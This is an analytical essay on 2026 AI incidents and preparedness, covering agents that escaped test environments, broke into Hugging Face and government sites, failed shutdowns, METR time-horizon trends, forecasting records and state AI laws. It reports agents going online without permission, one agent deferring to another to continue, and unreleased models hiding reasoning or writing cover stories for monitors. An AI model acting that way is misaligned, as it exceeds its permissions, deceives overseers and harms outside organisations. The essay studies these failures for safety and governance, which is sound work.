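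The facts about OpenAI's safeguards strongly support her. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these evaluations. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could make a model attack the surrounding systems less than a hundredth as often during ExploitGym. When it resumed training its most advanced models in October, it barred them from the internet.

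Khlaaf's account explains why the agents got out, but not why they tried. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. One stopped for this reason, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority over it, told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. A sealed environment would have contained all of them, but it would not have changed how they behaved, and many customers want agents that can use the internet.

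Her explanation is the best of the four for this accident, but it is not comforting. If basic precautions would have been enough, one of the world's leading AI companies failed to take them and ignored several signs that it needed to.

### The September incident

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of what had gone wrong and what it would change. It promised clearer rules about who could stop a run, and automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

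Less than four weeks later, another research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help answering a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates this to 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, gives 2 September, which would be only a week after the August promises.

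The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for about two and a half more hours, until somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI had clearly applied one lesson from July. In the summer, about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' behaviour and the discovery of what they had done. In September, a person knew about the problem within 20 minutes.

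OpenAI had not learned to act on the alert quickly enough. If this alert counted as one of the most severe, the 30-minute rule required someone to stop the run within roughly 45 minutes of the escape. The run lasted about two and three-quarter hours. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown would work, in which case a new safeguard weakened an old one. In August, OpenAI had described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as a goal it was still working towards, so staff had good reason not to rely on it.

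In both incidents, a model that should have been offline went online to get help with a task. Asking a chatbot for help is far less serious than breaking into 41 servers, but the incidents were of the same kind, and the work done in August had not removed the cause.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly in September than it had in June, when its staff let a run continue after an alert. Although the September incident had no known victim, the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, and decided to retrain the model involved from the beginning. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

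The pause also came within hours of OpenAI's admission that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, so public pressure may have played a part. It was fairly short, and training resumed on 1 October.

Later that month, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. It is far better to find them in a deliberate search than after an attack, but OpenAI had resumed training without knowing about them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind. It admitted that it could not yet make its safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

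### Other accidents, and who found them

Other developers had this problem too. In April, Anthropic disclosed that one of its researchers had received an email from Mythos, a model that should not have been able to send one. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. In August, Meta disclosed a case, and OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside companies testing its models had seen them act beyond the intended limits of a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also mentions disclosures by British government researchers.

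Anthropic's search is a good example of a warning that worked. A competitor's accident led Anthropic to look for the same failure in its own systems, and it found some cases.

OpenAI had also learned from small accidents inside the company. Earlier in the year it gave staff a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model sometimes tried to get around its restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explains that training had taught the model to persist, and it did so even when the obstacle was a security barrier. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures with the new safeguards, it caught considerably more of them and judged the rest minor.

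But a company can learn a lesson on one system and fail to apply it to another. OpenAI published this success on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had monitored this model closely because staff were using it, but it ran its evaluations on a separate system without the same monitoring.

Ordinary users notice some accidents immediately, such as the deletion of a database. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international database of incidents, describes a case that directly harmed people and their businesses. When a model copies data or posts messages, everything still appears to be in order, so someone has to look for evidence of the accident.

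People outside the company that developed the AI have often been the ones to report such accidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes the wiki mentioned earlier as a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts. Outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the site's editing history. The day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

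In June, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. By early October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it was still searching about 50 million gigabytes of data.

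### Why some warnings are ignored

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, argues that little about the July attack was new. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos could escape from a test environment, and that the model had posted on public web pages without being told to. Hardly anyone outside the field reacted. The essay also lists several deliberate attacks in which people used AI to do most of the hacking, including one on nine Mexican government agencies.

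It attributes this to how the incidents were presented. Anthropic had described the Mythos escape in a 244-page technical document, whereas in July the companies themselves said publicly that the matter was serious. Members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure.

The essay acknowledges that the July attack was also worse, because it had an innocent victim and OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws that nobody knew about. But if the essay is even partly right, AI companies have a lot of control over which accidents count as warnings. A company that says little about an accident can avoid an investigation, and the law did not require OpenAI to disclose even the attack on Hugging Face.

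### How to read the pattern so far

Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of the escapes, and most of the organisations affected lost little or nothing. This supports the view that accidents start small, but it is weaker evidence that they will stay small, because the agents chose their targets for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. They broke into Hugging Face because they thought it had information about their test. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

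OpenAI failed to learn less often than the number of incidents suggests, because much of what it disclosed in September had happened earlier in the summer, before it made its main changes. Those earlier incidents show how widespread the problem was, but they are weak evidence of whether the changes worked. The September escape is a much better test, and OpenAI did well at detecting it but badly at stopping it.

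A single test can't settle the matter, but this one suggests that the chance of fixing the underlying cause after any one accident was low in the first half of 2026 and has risen since. It also shows that a company can take a warning seriously, spend heavily on it and still have a similar accident within weeks.

### What would show that warnings are working

A better record of small accidents would make it possible to tell whether they give warning of large ones. Calcalist quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. Companies therefore decide for themselves which incidents to count, and one that looks hard for them can seem more dangerous than a careless one.

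The first requirement is an accident rate instead of a total. If agents do four times as much work next year and cause twice as many accidents, the rate has halved. Companies could also publish how long each incident lasted before anyone noticed, and how much longer it took to stop. OpenAI's figures for September are useful for this reason.

After each serious accident, investigators could check whether a smaller one of the same kind came first. The attack on Hugging Face clearly had such a precursor, since a team at OpenAI had seen the behaviour more than six weeks earlier. If serious accidents continue to have precursors, and the same cause rarely leads to another accident after it has been fixed, people are learning. If serious accidents start happening without smaller ones first, small accidents are no longer useful as warnings, however carefully people study them.

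Incidents that nobody finds are harder to count, but the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake could help. Suppose a company's own monitors find 60 incidents in a set of records, and outside investigators, searching the same records independently, find 40. If 24 incidents are on both lists, the company found 24 of the outsiders' 40, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all incidents. The true total would then be about 100. The two searches together found 76, so about 24 would remain undiscovered.

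The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, as they would be if agents were hiding them. Companies could partly check for this by staging incidents, including well-hidden ones, without telling the staff who are supposed to catch them. Staged incidents would also test the automatic shutdown before anyone needs it.

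## How fast and how surprising recent capability gains have been

Accident records and staged incidents take months to produce useful results, and those results describe the models in use at the time. How long the results stay useful depends on how quickly newer models improve and how well anyone can predict their capabilities.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most widely discussed measure of the speed of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check its work for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

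P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes people time t, and b controls how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a newcomer to the project roughly two hours, though it is often misread as the time the agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do, and somebody who already knew the project might also need much less than two hours. Unlike most jobs, the tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can check.

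### How fast time horizons have grown

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and the record had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR revised these estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old scores for the earliest models) |
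| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the revision, estimated the current growth rate at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies would not be able to keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it used a large share of their computing power.

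That slowdown had not shown up by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks.

The one-hour horizon from March 2025 and the 27-hour horizon from November 2026 are not strictly comparable, because the same model can have a different horizon on a different set of tasks. In the January revision, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mostly because the tasks had changed. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set and estimated the rest. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set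 unreliable.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a small improvement in a model can move its time horizon across most of that range. The leading models crossed the range between 2023 and early 2025. This could explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years, but not the growth since March 2025, by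 which time horizons were already above half an hour.

### Where progress has been slower

Progress seems to be fastest on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which had little early data.

METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam adds that between June and October, the length of task that AI could do reliably in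 OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend.

These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. They are less reassuring about accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because breaking into a server has a checkable result.

### What forecasters expected

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026. On 14 January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra allowed that progress might have sped up. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

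In February, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That month, in the Planned Obsolescence post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called her January forecasts "much too conservative". She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She knew METR's estimate was very uncertain, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

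METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the February guess. Cotra may have overreacted to one noisy measurement, but both forecasts were about tasks like METR's old ones, and the new tasks are harder. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of just over five hours in November 2025 would have reached about 54 hours a year later, twice the figure METR reported, so either the new tasks lower the estimate or the old ones raised it.

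November's figure may be too high or too low. If it were off by up to the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible, the true horizon would be between 12 and 62 hours. That range includes all of Cotra's central range for January, but not 100 hours. The forecast period also had a few weeks left, and METR's figure covers only public models.

Cotra also doubts that very long horizons mean much. A team can usefully divide a project that would take one person a year, but not an hour of debugging. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length, if other agents could divide the work well. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

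One person's forecasts for one year are a small sample. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and most of the rest experts on particular risks. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared their predictions with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI progress by mid-2025.

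| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Participants overestimated progress on some ways of fighting climate change, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the result. The result weakens the case for trusting superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk based on their record in other areas, though four related questions cannot show that forecasters always underestimate AI.

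Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress have been surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the speed-up METR found at Anthropic "very unexpected". In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in their group, had put the chance that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029 at 50%. By November, everyone in the group thought AI would probably reach that point in 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found that AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

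### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of an abrupt gain. Patel recounts that in 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that people had neglected or already nearly solved.

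In October, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved before. In November, another, the Riemann hypothesis, was also proved with AI.

OpenAI also released hundreds of other results on 6 October. Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Releasing the results all at once probably made the gain look more sudden to outsiders than to people inside the company.

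This came much sooner than AI researchers had expected. In a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, and it did so in about three.

The results changed Patel's mind about AI in general. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

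The argument depends on how similar AI research is to mathematics. Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less. A mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know which change improves training. The transformer, for example, combined existing ideas, and an AI researcher quoted by Patel thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

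Patel is probably right that many useful improvements to AI are well-defined problems. But someone has to choose which problems are worth the computing power, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Progress in mathematics does not automatically carry over even to programming. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

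### Sudden abilities or sudden scores

Researchers had argued for years about whether abilities like these really appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero across versions of GPT-3 up to about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of a model's connections), then rose sharply.

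Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring. If an answer earns a point only when every digit is right, the score can leap while accuracy on each digit improves steadily, as with the ten-step task described earlier. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring methods, each all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt.

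This explains many of the jumps, but some remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their errors in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Later work has made some jumps predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve that could be estimated from weaker models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained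 with up to four times as much computing power.

A factor of four is a small gap when capabilities grow as quickly as they have lately, and both methods work only if someone chooses the task in advance. The dispute also matters less for accidents than it may seem, because success is often all-or-nothing outside tests too. A proof with one false step fails, and so does a break-in that gets past only four of five defences.

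### Algorithms, computing power and AI's own contribution

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. If this is right, outsiders can't foresee most gains by counting chips and data centres. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, so these models used at most about five times as much.

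*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models that had taken different tests on a common scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which would make them 216 times as efficient after three years. Estimates like this tend to count every gain that computing power doesn't explain, such as gains from better training data, as algorithmic progress, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse the comparison.

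Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but says that public estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's models have usually been too high. Outsiders have therefore been wrong about the most visible part of AI development, and they know even less about the algorithms.

AI itself may be responsible for some of the acceleration. METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the report that surprised Lifland and colleagues, guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. The twofold speed-up is a central estimate, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

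Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵, where L is research labour and C is research computing power. If both double, progress doubles, but computing power accounts for 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

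Davidson thought a doubling driven by extra labour ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power would strongly limit automated research. If much of the doubling came from more computing power instead, it is weaker evidence against that view. But Tadepalli infers Anthropic's purchases partly from the company's incentives, and METR saw internal evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish, so outsiders can't determine how much computing power contributed.

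### Which gains were fast and which were unexpected

Software time horizons grew quickly, but not much faster than a careful forecaster expected at the start of 2026. Progress in mathematics was fast and unexpected. AI's contribution to its own development probably also grew quickly and unexpectedly, though the evidence for this is much weaker. Progress on work that depends on judgement has been slower and seems to have surprised few people.

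An ability can also surprise people when no published score has jumped. Time horizons measure how well an agent does a set task, so they did not indicate that hundreds of OpenAI's agents would organise an attack together.

Karnofsky was most worried about progress that is both rapid and unexpected, and AI's progress in mathematics shows that this can happen. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad about 15 months before it solved a Millennium Prize problem. The first result gave some warning, but few people took it as a sign that the second was so close.

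## Whether institutions can prepare in time

A warning is useful only if people respond to it before the larger danger arrives. A company or government has to get through four steps:

1. Notice the danger.
2. Agree that it is real.
3. Act, for example by changing how it trains models or by passing a law.
4. Check that the action worked.

OpenAI went through all four in 2026. The company took about eight weeks to find out what its agents were doing and another four to announce slower training. The escape in September showed that its new safeguards had only partly worked. Governments usually have less information than the company and need many more people to agree.

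Agreement about the risk may take longest of all. In the 2023 study that brought sceptics and concerned forecasters together, eight weeks of debate hardly changed the sceptics' median estimate of the risk.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

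In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which first circulated in 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. People took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and they feared there would be less time to respond to AI.

The argument works well for cheap preparations. A $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The argument works less well for measures that are expensive or could make things worse. It therefore supports steps such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and training inspectors to understand AI, which would be useful under most theories of how an accident might happen.

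Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also wanted governments to immediately build the ability to halt the development of a dangerous system. Progress since then has come mostly from companies. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026.

### State laws and the accident they missed

Three US states have made some of these measures compulsory for the largest developers.

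| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Some main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

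The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits.

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack. Booth explains that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only incidents that risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that the governor signed.

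A high reporting threshold leaves out the accidents that are most useful as warnings. Suppose one kind of failure causes $1 million of damage, then $10 million, then $100 million and finally $2 billion. If companies report only the last, regulators don't hear about the three earlier accidents that could have helped them prevent it. The laws cover the risk of harm as well as actual harm, but the company is the first to judge how large the risk was.

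If over half of UK firms have had trouble with an agent, simply lowering the threshold could bring regulators far more reports than they could read. It might be better to define some incidents by what the system did. For example, developers could be required to report any agent that leaves a test environment without permission, even if it does no damage.

The laws also barely cover models that companies use only internally. According to Booth, in July no law governed the security of such use. The EU's rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blamed for most of the attack either (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). California took another route in November and sued OpenAI as a "public nuisance" (Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*). A lawsuit may reveal new facts, but California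 filed this one four months after the attack.

### The June 2026 restriction

Governments can act much faster when they already have the power to do so. In spring 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently because of concerns about cyberattacks and a shortage of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no stated threshold for blocking a model and no specific authority to block one, so Anthropic could in theory have refused.

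Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. An executive order that month had called only for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

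The restriction is good evidence that a government can take a model off the market without waiting years for a new law, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which models are dangerous. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether its interventions make anyone safer.

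Controls on release also do nothing about accidents inside a company. On 27 June, while Anthropic's models were off the market, OpenAI staff received an alert about agents in an internal evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

### Voluntary slowdowns and the pressure to compete

People who build these systems have also asked for help in slowing down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint letter. The letter had nearly 1,400 signatures by the time Platformer published *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, who was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now runs Anthropic.

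The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, because companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

To see how this pressure works, suppose companies A and B are each worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would make both worthless. A company that skips some safety work adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, which costs each company $1 billion on average. If only one company skips the work, it also takes $3 billion of business from the other.

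| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −$4 billion, B: +$2 billion |
| **A skips it** | A: +$2 billion, B: −$4 billion | A: −$2 billion, B: −$2 billion |

A and B are each $2 billion better off skipping the work, whatever the other does. But if both skip it, each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had been careful. Everyone else may lose far more. If the catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, the extra two percentage points of risk add $200 billion to the expected loss. An executive could therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down first.

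Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and customers who avoid unreliable agents. OpenAI did slow down alone. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it announced it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News 2026, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*).

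The slowdown set OpenAI back, but only to a limited extent. The Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) says OpenAI still expected to release new models soon. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, so a rival without such monitoring could do about a fifth more of the same work on the same computers. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that it was earning much less than Anthropic. Some readers wondered whether "safety" might become an excuse for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders had no good way to check. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun.

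In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that the whole industry had to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to rivals agreeing to do so, which they say breaks antitrust law and makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But in the example above, only an agreement gets both companies to do the safety work. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

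Critics have good reasons to distrust such an agreement. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. A slowdown could protect its lead. These objections count more against letting companies write and enforce the rules than against slowing down. A government could set the pace and check that everyone kept to it, but Farrell notes that President Trump has called the threat to humanity a "hoax". An agreement among American companies would also leave out their competitors in China.

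### Models the public can't see

How long institutions have to prepare depends on who receives the warning. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

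The article cites anonymous sources and gives no measurements, so it can't show how large the gap is. But public events support the claim that a gap exists. Unreleased models proved the Riemann hypothesis and carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

If outsiders can test only released models, their warning time shrinks by however far ahead the companies' internal models are. For example, if internal models are six months ahead and capability doubles every 3.6 months, the internal models would be about three times as capable as any the public had seen, and an 18-month warning would be only 12 months for outsiders.

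Some employees have discussed keeping the most powerful models internal permanently. This would prevent accidents among customers and make misuse harder, but it would leave regulators and independent researchers with even less to examine, while the company could still use the models to write its code and train their successors. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the July attack is a clear example of this.

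### Ways to act sooner

Institutions can save time by deciding in advance how to respond. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on such rules, because sceptics expect the rules never to apply. They also proposed that, until governments had such rules, companies should make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if their AI systems showed certain dangerous abilities.

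Astra was a real test of such a commitment. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such commitments are meant to make developers act before the evidence is conclusive, and OpenAI began to slow down when it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. It concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

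However, Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, so the attack on Hugging Face came from models below it. A threshold based on ability alone can miss a less capable model that is more likely to break rules or has weaker safeguards. OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were enough. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to set the limits and outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development.

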